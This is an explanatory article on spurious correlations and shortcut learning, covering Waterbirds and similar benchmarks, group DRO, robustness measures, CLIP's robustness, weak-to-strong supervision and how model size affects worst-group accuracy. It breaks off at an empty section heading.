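# Do larger pretrained models rely less on spurious correlations?

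## Shortcuts, minority groups and weak supervisors

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in all the data the model will be used on. For example, photographs of boats usually show water, so a classifier can do well by detecting the water, but it will then fail on a boat in a dry dock. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which also uses the example of a boat and its background, describes the link as statistical but not causal.

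The core feature is the one that determines the label in every setting, here the shape of the boat. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses the spuriously correlated feature instead of the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes diagnostic models that detected pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Those models did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated, the ones who most need a diagnosis.

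### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a spurious correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

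A group is all examples with the same label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, and the two that break the usual pairing of bird and background are the minority groups. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, lists the number of examples in each group. The last column adds the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only rule |
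|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

This rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, for an average accuracy of 95%, but it is wrong on every image in both minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is therefore 0%. A rule that used only the bird would score 100% on both measures, so the two rules differ by 5 points in average accuracy and 100 points in worst-group accuracy.

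Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because 5% of a small set would leave too few minority images to measure accuracy reliably. The background rule would therefore score 50% if every test image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight the accuracy in each of the four groups by the group's share of the training set, which gives the rule 95%, so their averages estimate accuracy on data with the same correlation as the training set.

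### Other test sets with the same structure

CelebA is a set of celebrity face images. The label is whether the person has blond hair, the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The shortcut is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. *ExMap* lists 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, so a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. But being male strongly predicts not being blond, since only about 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. A model that relies on this pattern will mostly err by classifying blond men as not blond.

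Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a negation word predicts contradiction. Dividing the examples by label and by whether they contain a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples that Sagawa and colleagues used.

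The CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. A model that relies on this shortcut flags harmless comments because they name a race or religion.

UrbanCars images have two spurious features, the background and a second object. Each image shows a city car or a country car, and both features usually match the car. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how image classifiers use such cues, reports a 95% match between object and car. The binary label and two binary spurious features give eight groups.

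### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training minimises average loss. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for each example, small when the model gives the right label high probability and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the mean penalty over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

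Models are usually trained to minimise the average loss over all training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73% of the training examples and waterbirds on land about 1%, so a model that learns to predict the bird type from the background has already removed most of its errors. Relying on the background is consistent with the training objective, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves, for a regression setting, that using the spurious feature can lower the loss on new data from the same source.

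Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to minimize average loss until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including those from minority groups. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The same procedure gave 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI with the language model BERT. A rule that used only the background would score 0% on the worst Waterbirds group, so the network had also learned something about birds. Reliance on a shortcut can therefore be partial, and its degree depends on when training stops. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the background rule.

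On UrbanCars, when one of the two cues is misleading, the other can keep accuracy high. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on removing shortcuts, reports that a model trained to minimize average loss gets 98.5% accuracy on data like its training data, but 20.0% on the worst group. Accuracy falls by 8 points when only the background conflicts with the car, by 10 when only the object does, and by 61 when both do, so testing one cue at a time would make the model look fairly robust.

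If the groups are known, there is a more direct approach. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the overall average with the average loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight when that group's loss is high, and scales every update by the weight of the example's group. Classifying birds by background no longer keeps the training objective low, because the loss on the 56 waterbirds shown against a forest is no longer diluted by the larger groups.

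Changing the objective does little, though, if the network can fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. Without further constraints on training, group DRO had the same 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had to add a strong penalty on large parameters or stop training early. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3% for average-loss training under the same penalty.

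Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time, so someone must guess the shortcut before training. The guess can be rough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender.

A simpler method related to group DRO weights each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups contribute equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used this weighting in its main experiments on model size, which affects how far the results apply to ordinary training.

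### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

The ResNet-50 and BERT models in these experiments were pretrained, meaning they were trained on broad data before being adapted to the task. Image models may be pretrained on a large labelled collection or on captioned pictures from the web, and language models are pretrained mostly on text. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on task data. It can change all the parameters, or it can leave the pretrained network unchanged and fit only a last layer that turns the network's internal features into a label.

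In zero-shot use, a model performs a task without being trained on it. A model pretrained on captioned images can compare a photograph with two phrases, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and choose the closer match. A language model can answer a question about two sentences using only the wording of the prompt.

A fine-tuned model may learn a shortcut from the task data, from pretraining or from both. A zero-shot model was not trained on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, so it cannot have learned the 95% correlation between bird type and background from them. But it may well have learned a similar link in pretraining, because web photographs of gulls presumably show the sea more often than a forest.

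### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The studies discussed so far used correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when labels are wrong because they come from a model less capable than the one being trained. The team at OpenAI worried that people may in future have to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. As a stand-in for that situation, they had small models supervise large ones.

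The procedure has a few steps. A small pretrained model, the supervisor, learns the task from true labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and its answers are called pseudolabels. A stronger pretrained model, the student, learns from the pseudolabels and never sees the true ones. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tune the strong model on true labels, which gives a rough ceiling. (Many papers say teacher for supervisor.)

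Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors, even though the training objective rewards copying the supervisor's mistakes. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from labels produced by a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. They argue that the strong model already represents the task well internally, so the weak labels only have to identify the task.

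This could work when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. If it mislabels birds at random, no simple rule fits its errors, and the rule that fits most of the labels is still the true one. A shortcut is different because its errors form a pattern. Suppose the supervisor labels the Waterbirds training images by background alone. It calls all 3,554 land scenes landbirds and all 1,241 water scenes waterbirds. A student that also used the background would match every pseudolabel, while one that identified every bird correctly would disagree with 240 of them, and training would count each disagreement as an error. Will the student learn to classify by bird or by background?

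The background predicts the pseudolabels better than the bird does, so if the student still learns to use the bird, the cause must lie in the student itself. For instance, pretraining may have made bird shape much easier to use than scenery, or training may stop before the student has fitted the last 5% of the labels. Burns and colleagues caution that their strong models may not have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model's errors, which would make copying easier to avoid in their experiments than in the case they worry about. This probably gives little protection against a background shortcut, since any capable image model can tell a lake from a forest.

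An actual supervisor would be less extreme. One that gets 60% of its worst group right will label many minority images correctly, and those labels match the bird rather than the background. The choice of images for the supervisor to label also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, point out that a spurious correlation can reach the pseudolabels through the labelled data used to train the supervisor or through the unlabelled data it is applied to. Balancing the unlabelled data can make the labels less informative. If half of each kind of bird stood on the wrong background, a pure background supervisor's labels would carry no information about the birds.

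The hope that the student learns birds anyway rests on three premises, and each of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts. If they do not, the student may favour backgrounds even with correct labels, and a weak supervisor is only part of the problem.
2. The reliance that remains in the student is not the supervisor's. Suppose the student has a weakness for some other cue, such as whether the bird is swimming. It then has no reason of its own to agree that a gull in a bamboo forest is a landbird. If both models learned from much the same web pictures, they may share the weakness for backgrounds, and the student's own inclination would confirm the wrong label.
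3. Training on the supervisor's labels does not put the shortcut back. A model might classify birds by shape in zero-shot use and still pick up the background rule from thousands of pseudolabels that follow it. Fine-tuning can do damage even without a biased supervisor: Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which it sometimes left models less accurate on shifted data than zero-shot prompting had.

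## What it means to rely less on a shortcut

Researchers measure reliance on shortcuts in at least four ways, and a larger model can look better on one but not on another. So whether the first premise holds depends partly on which measure is used.

### Four measures

In symbols, the worst-group accuracy of a model $f$ over the groups $g$ is

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy remains a standard metric. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses it as the primary metric and also reports average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy measures how often a model fails where the usual correlation breaks, but not why. A model may misclassify waterbirds on land because it follows the background, or because it is bad at recognising birds. The metric also covers only predefined groups.

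The robustness gap subtracts worst-group accuracy from average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(f) - \mathrm{WGA}(f)$$

Measuring the gap in error rates between groups removes some of the effect of general ability, since a model that errs equally often in every group has a gap of zero. But a model that guesses at random also has a gap of zero, and the gap includes the effect of anything besides the shortcut that makes the minority images hard.

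CounterAnimals is a test set for the CLIP family of models, which learn to match images with their captions. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their typical habitat and some against an uncommon background, such as polar bears on grass. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model scored more than 5 points lower on the uncommon backgrounds. But for some models the gap hardly changed when the researchers isolated the animal from its background before classifying it, staying at around 10 points for one model and 6 for another. The background therefore cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar categories.

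Effective robustness compares a model with other models of the same ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on shifted data, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that standard models reach when their ordinary accuracy is $x$. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but we might have expected it to do better still, given its accuracy on ordinary data.

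A model with a positive $\rho$ is not necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues tested models that had been trained against tiny deliberate changes to pixels. These models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. $\rho$ also covers any difference between the two test sets, which may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

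Counterfactual sensitivity is the most direct of the four. Take each image $x_i$, make a copy $x_i'$ in which only the spurious feature differs, and count how often the prediction changes:

$$\mathrm{CS}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\right]$$

Measuring a model's sensitivity to the background in Waterbirds means pasting the same gull onto a lake and onto a forest and comparing the model's predictions. Sensitivity doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that calls every bird a landbird has a sensitivity of zero. The test also requires changing the shortcut and nothing else, which is easy for the background behind a pasted bird but hard for gender in a photograph of a face.

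*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) used a similar measure, adding noise only to the region that held a spurious feature. For loggerhead turtles, where the feature was in the background, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. A CLIP model fell from 84.6% to 30.8%, and a vision transformer of the same architecture without CLIP training fell from 76.9% to 46.2%. The most accurate of these models was also the most sensitive to the noise. However, this is only one class, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 65 photographs. Noise is also a cruder change than a new background, because it adds an unfamiliar texture as well as hiding the cue.

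### An invented pair of models

Suppose we train a small and a large model on a dataset like Waterbirds, in which 5% of the images show a bird on the wrong background. The accuracies below are made up.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Robustness gap | 30 points | 31 points |

Worst-group accuracy rose and the gap widened. To see how both can happen, suppose each model answers by the background on a share $s$ of all images and, on the rest, identifies the bird correctly with probability $a$, which is the same in every group. Then accuracy is $(1-s)a$ on minority images and $(1-s)a + s$ on the others, where the background gives the right answer. The average is $(1-s)a + 0.95s$, so the gap between average and minority accuracy is $0.95s$.

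Solving for the two unknowns gives $s = 32\%$ and $a = 88\%$ for the small model, and $s = 33\%$ and $a = 98\%$ for the large one. The large model follows the background about as often as the small one, so its whole gain in worst-group accuracy comes from being much better at recognising the bird when it uses the bird. It is "more robust" in that it makes 34 errors per hundred images in the worst group instead of 40. It is also "no less reliant", since swapping the background would change about a third of either model's predictions.

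Minority images also account for more of the large model's errors, at over half compared with a fifth for the small model.

This calculation assumes equal difficulty. If the minority birds were also smaller or partly hidden, the same accuracies would fit a lower $s$, and only an experiment that swapped backgrounds could show whether $s$ is lower. Calculating effective robustness would also require knowing how other models perform. If other models with 97% average accuracy usually reached 70% on the worst group, the large model would score −4, and if they usually reached 62%, it would score +4.

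*From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP models distinguish true images of a class from images that contain only a spurious cue for it, and from images of unrelated classes. Larger models did better at both, so some of their advantage on the spurious cues could come from better recognition in general rather than from relying less on the cues.

### What "larger" bundles together

People may call one pretrained model larger than another because it has more parameters or because it learned from more data. Its data may also cover more kinds of scene, style or text, or be curated differently, for instance by removing duplicates and badly captioned images. Developers tend to change several of these at once, so comparing two public models rarely isolates the effect of any one.

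The CLIP model whose CounterAnimals gap stayed at 6 points, for example, has more parameters than the one whose gap stayed at 10, but it also learned from a different collection of images, filtered by a different method. Nobody can tell from this pair which difference mattered. Researchers have to train models of several sizes on the same data to isolate the effect of parameter count, and hold the amount of data fixed to isolate the effect of its breadth.

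### Accuracy on the line

Much of the support for the idea that larger models rely less on shortcuts comes from tests on shifted data. In 2020 Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models on versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, while ObjectNet shows household objects against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. Accuracy on the original ImageNet predicted accuracy on these two versions almost perfectly. On rescaled axes, a straight line fitted the standard models with $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

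Very little moved a model above that line on these test sets. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and they gained only a point or two of effective robustness. Even that gain was inconsistent. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.23.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as classifying satellite images. They also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, using between 1% and 80% of a standard training set. All of these moved models along the line, so more parameters or more images of the same kind improved accuracy on shifted data only as much as the improvement in ordinary accuracy predicted. Pretraining on other data left the line unchanged for satellite images but changed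 it for wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

Some results did not follow the line. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears, and it also suggests where it should fail. Two classes form clouds of points around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. The shift rescales the centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, accuracy before the shift ($D$) and after it ($D'$) then satisfy

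$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The approximation improves as $d$ grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. But reversing a spurious feature is not a random push. It moves the data along a direction that the classifier learned to use, so the theory gives no reason to expect a line.

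Experiments with spurious correlations support this. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy is moon-shaped instead of a straight line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on coloured digits with enough wrong labels in the training set, models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. This is relevant to weak supervision because some pseudolabels are wrong.

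*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated an extreme case in which colour agreed with the label in up to 98% of training examples and disagreed with it equally often at test. As the correlation grew stronger, training accuracy rose towards 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%, while a rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Similarly, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* found that once the core and spurious features vary independently, a lower bound on the loss rises with reliance on the spurious feature.

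The problem also affects methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups involve a strong spurious correlation but work on subpopulations without one. A good score on the usual line is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on the worst group.

### Pretraining and shifted text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen language models on seven datasets. They trained models on one kind of text, such as short reviews by film critics, and tested them on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, an older kind of network, performed over 35% worse on the new kind of text, while RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, improved slightly.

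Larger versions of BERT and of a related model, ALBERT, did not have a smaller drop than the smaller versions. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger pretraining dataset as one of the main differences. But the amount of text cannot be the full explanation, because some of the weaker models used GloVe word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion.

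These are small models by current standards, and the advantage was not universal even then. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust to noisy data than the older models.

One of the 2020 results shows that testing a model on a new type of text may reveal little about its shortcuts. After training on MultiNLI examples based on telephone conversations, BERT scored 81.4% on more of them, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Its accuracy barely changed with the type of text, but in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group was about 17 points below its average. The shortcuts probably work across text types because people wrote the second sentences under the same instructions for all of them. "Nobody"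 and "never" would then predict contradiction in the letters as well as in the telephone calls.

Such cues can be strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small model on SNLI, a similar dataset with three balanced labels. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with only the second, where chance is 33.3%. These scores show how much the cue could contribute, but they don't measure how much the full model used it.

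### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The best-known evidence from images is also from 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP and tested it on seven shifted versions of ImageNet without training it on ImageNet. It reduced the difference between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75% compared with standard ImageNet models. (They call this difference the robustness gap, but it compares two datasets and not groups within one.)

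"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that fitting a last layer to CLIP's features on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. The paper raises the possibility that the gain came from spurious correlations in ImageNet, but gives no confident answer.

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated five of them: the amount of training data, its distribution, language in training, language in the prompts, and the loss, which pulls matching images and captions together. They did not need to test the number of parameters, because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference to CLIP's effective robustness. Experiments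 with random subsets of the same data had ruled out the amount of training data as an explanation.

Fang and colleagues tested whether learning from language makes models more robust, and found that the choice of training images mattered instead. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both models showed the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets. They also used a broader collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A model trained first on the images alone, and then on class names found by simple text search in 11% of the captions, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP training on the full captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the prompts, or using a similar loss on ImageNet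 alone, added little or no robustness.

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) revisited whether language supervision makes models more robust and concluded that captions do. But neither position attributes robustness to the number of parameters.

CLIP may do well on sketches because its web training data contains images much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, about 8.3 million images, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among ImageNet models, a model with the same ordinary accuracy would score roughly 14% on sketches, so these similar images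 explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But many other sketches and paintings were still in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 7.9% of their LAION images were renditions of this kind, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They built a classifier to keep only natural photographs, which left 57 million images. CLIP trained on these did markedly worse on sketches and art. They concluded that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new styles.

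The two results are compatible. A model does not need to have seen a near-copy of a particular sketch, but it does seem to need sketches in its training data. This suggests that CLIP's robustness comes more from broad training data than from a general ability to ignore misleading features. A result from Radford and colleagues also hints at this. CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, and a simple classifier on raw pixels did better.

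### From new styles to shortcuts

A model can have high effective robustness while relying entirely on a shortcut, because a change of style can leave the spurious correlation intact. For example, if every Waterbirds photograph were turned into a watercolour, and 95% of the birds were still on the matching background, a rule that used only the background and could recognise painted water would score 95% before and after. If other models lost accuracy on the paintings, this rule would have high effective robustness. Its worst-group accuracy would still be 0%, because it would misclassify every bird in the minority groups, where the correlation is reversed.

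Radford and colleagues present their results with a related warning that a model used without task training can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data. For example, *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders shown against a beach, which is worse than guessing.

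There is still a reasonable case for counting results on shifted data as evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that shifted examples are unlikely to contain the same accidental patterns as the training set, so a model that depends on those patterns should do worse on the shifted examples. Part of the disagreement is over the word "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many papers apply it to any correlation that fails under a shift. By that definition, a model whose performance drops less under a shift relies less on the correlations that the shift broke.

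That argument applies only to those correlations, so it matters what each test set changes. The telephone and letter examples probably kept the negation cue. Sketches remove texture and often the background, but they don't make those cues point to the wrong answer. ObjectNet is the best reason for optimism, because its random backgrounds break the link between object and scene, and CLIP keeps its advantage there. Fitting CLIP's last layer to ImageNet then lowered its ObjectNet score by 3.8 points, as we would expect if the new layer had picked up background cues. But ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so some of CLIP's advantage there may have nothing to do with backgrounds.

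## Model size when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on biased data

Enlarging a model can make it do better or worse on minority groups when the task data contain a shortcut. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models made more errors on the worst-performing group. In 2021, Pham and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors on that group, or about as many. Both teams used Waterbirds and CelebA, but they enlarged different parts of the model and minimised different objectives, which explains most of the disagreement.

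### More room to memorise

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed each image through a pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed parameters. They multiplied its output by a random matrix, set negative values to zero, and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting random features. Model size was the number of these features, which they varied from 1 to 10,000. They weighted the training examples so that all four groups counted equally.

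The model with the lowest worst-group test error had only 90 random features. It misclassified 17.7% of its worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training image, made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group test error was at least 42.4%. The pattern was the same on CelebA with ResNet-10 models of different widths. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the widest ones exceeded 60%.

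Without the weighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size, at about 44% on Waterbirds and over 50% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a large model trained with weights did about as well as a model trained without them, so increasing the size removed the benefit of weighting but did little further harm.

To see why, consider how training chooses among the many solutions that fit all the data. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on examples it can separate perfectly, the weights $w$ end up pointing in the same direction as the solution to

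$$\min_{w}\ \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, and $\|w\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Training therefore favours the solution that fits every example with the smallest weights.

A small invented example shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 training images. A background feature is always correct, with $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. A bird feature should be $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, but it has the wrong sign in 20 images because some birds are small or blurred. Each image also has a private feature, such as a recognisable smudge, that is 1 for that image and 0 for the others. Putting weight on a private feature changes the answer for that image only, so it amounts to memorising the image.

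A classifier with a weight of 1 on the background fits 95 images. On the other 5, the background contributes $-1$, but the constraint requires a total of at least $+1$. Each of these images therefore needs a private weight of size 2, which adds 4 to the sum of squares.

| Rule | Images to memorise | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 5 | 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 |
| Bird | 20 | 1 + 20 × 4 = 81 |

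If the classifier can use both features, and the bird feature fails equally often whether or not the background matches the bird, the smallest solution puts a weight of 0.80 on the background and 0.16 on the bird. All the private features are zero in a new image, so the answer follows the background whenever the two features disagree. Although the classifier gets every training image right, it gets every new minority image wrong. A rule that used only the bird feature would get 80% right in each group.

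A small model has no private features, so it cannot memorise anything and must make some errors. If all four groups count equally, the background rule is wrong on half of the total weight and the bird rule on only 20%, so the weighting favours the bird rule. The weighting does not favour the bird rule in the large model, because either rule can bring the loss close to zero in every group.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for random data. When the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the sum of squared weights grows with the number of minority examples for a solution that uses the shortcut, but with the size of the whole training set for one that uses only the core feature. Their theorem guarantees that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, but only if minority examples make up no more than one in 2,001.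 Waterbirds has one in 20, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect on real datasets.

The mechanism also implies that size should stop doing harm once the groups are balanced. In the invented example, discarding 90 of the 95 majority images leaves five majority and five minority images. The background rule still has to memorise 5 images, but the bird rule has to memorise only 2, so its sum is 9, against 21 for the background rule. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from real datasets until all groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of them.

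A better bird feature would have the same effect. If the feature were misleading on only 2 of the 100 images, the bird rule's penalty would again be 9, without discarding any data. Pretraining probably matters most for improving features in this way. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, adding random features to a fixed network gave the model more ways to memorise but did not make birds easier to recognise. A larger pretrained network may offer more ways to memorise and also make birds easier to recognise.

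The scale of a model's features, like noise, can let a classifier use a shortcut with smaller weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear classifiers fitted to a pretrained model's features favour directions in which the features vary widely. If a feature takes values five times as large, a weight one fifth the size has the same effect, and the square of that weight is 1/25 as large. A linear classifier may therefore rely on the background simply because the network represents backgrounds with larger numbers.

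Their remedy, whitening, rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a spurious feature at five times the scale of the core feature, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features than examples, accuracy fell but stayed well above that of the ordinary classifier. Whitening can be applied without knowing what the shortcut is, which suggests that some reliance on shortcuts comes from how the last layer uses the features.

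### Enlarging the pretrained network

Pham and colleagues studied the more common case in which nobody has labelled the groups, so weighting them is impossible. They minimised the average loss and varied the depth and width of ResNet, VGG and MobileNet for images and BERT for text. They tested VGG and MobileNet only in pretrained form, but compared pretrained ResNet and BERT with the same networks trained from random parameters. They trained until the models fitted the training data almost completely, and averaged the test error over the last ten passes through that data.

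Larger pretrained models made fewer errors on the worst group of Waterbirds and of MultiNLI. On CelebA, size made little difference on either the blond hair task or a second task in which earrings predict lipstick. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size on any of the datasets.

They report that moving from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by approximately 18.39%, but they do not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original error. If the smaller network misclassified half of the worst group, the larger one would misclassify about 32% of it on the first reading and 41% on the second, so most of the error would remain either way. They also list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, less than half of what group DRO had reached.

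These results are compatible with those of 2020. Ordinary training performs badly on the worst group at every size, and it uses no group weighting that a larger model could cancel. The contrast between pretrained models and models trained from scratch also fits the memorisation account, because both kinds gain capacity as they grow, but only the pretrained ones also start with better features. But Pham and colleagues did not swap backgrounds, so some of the improvement may come from recognising birds better rather than relying less on the background.

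### Balancing the classes

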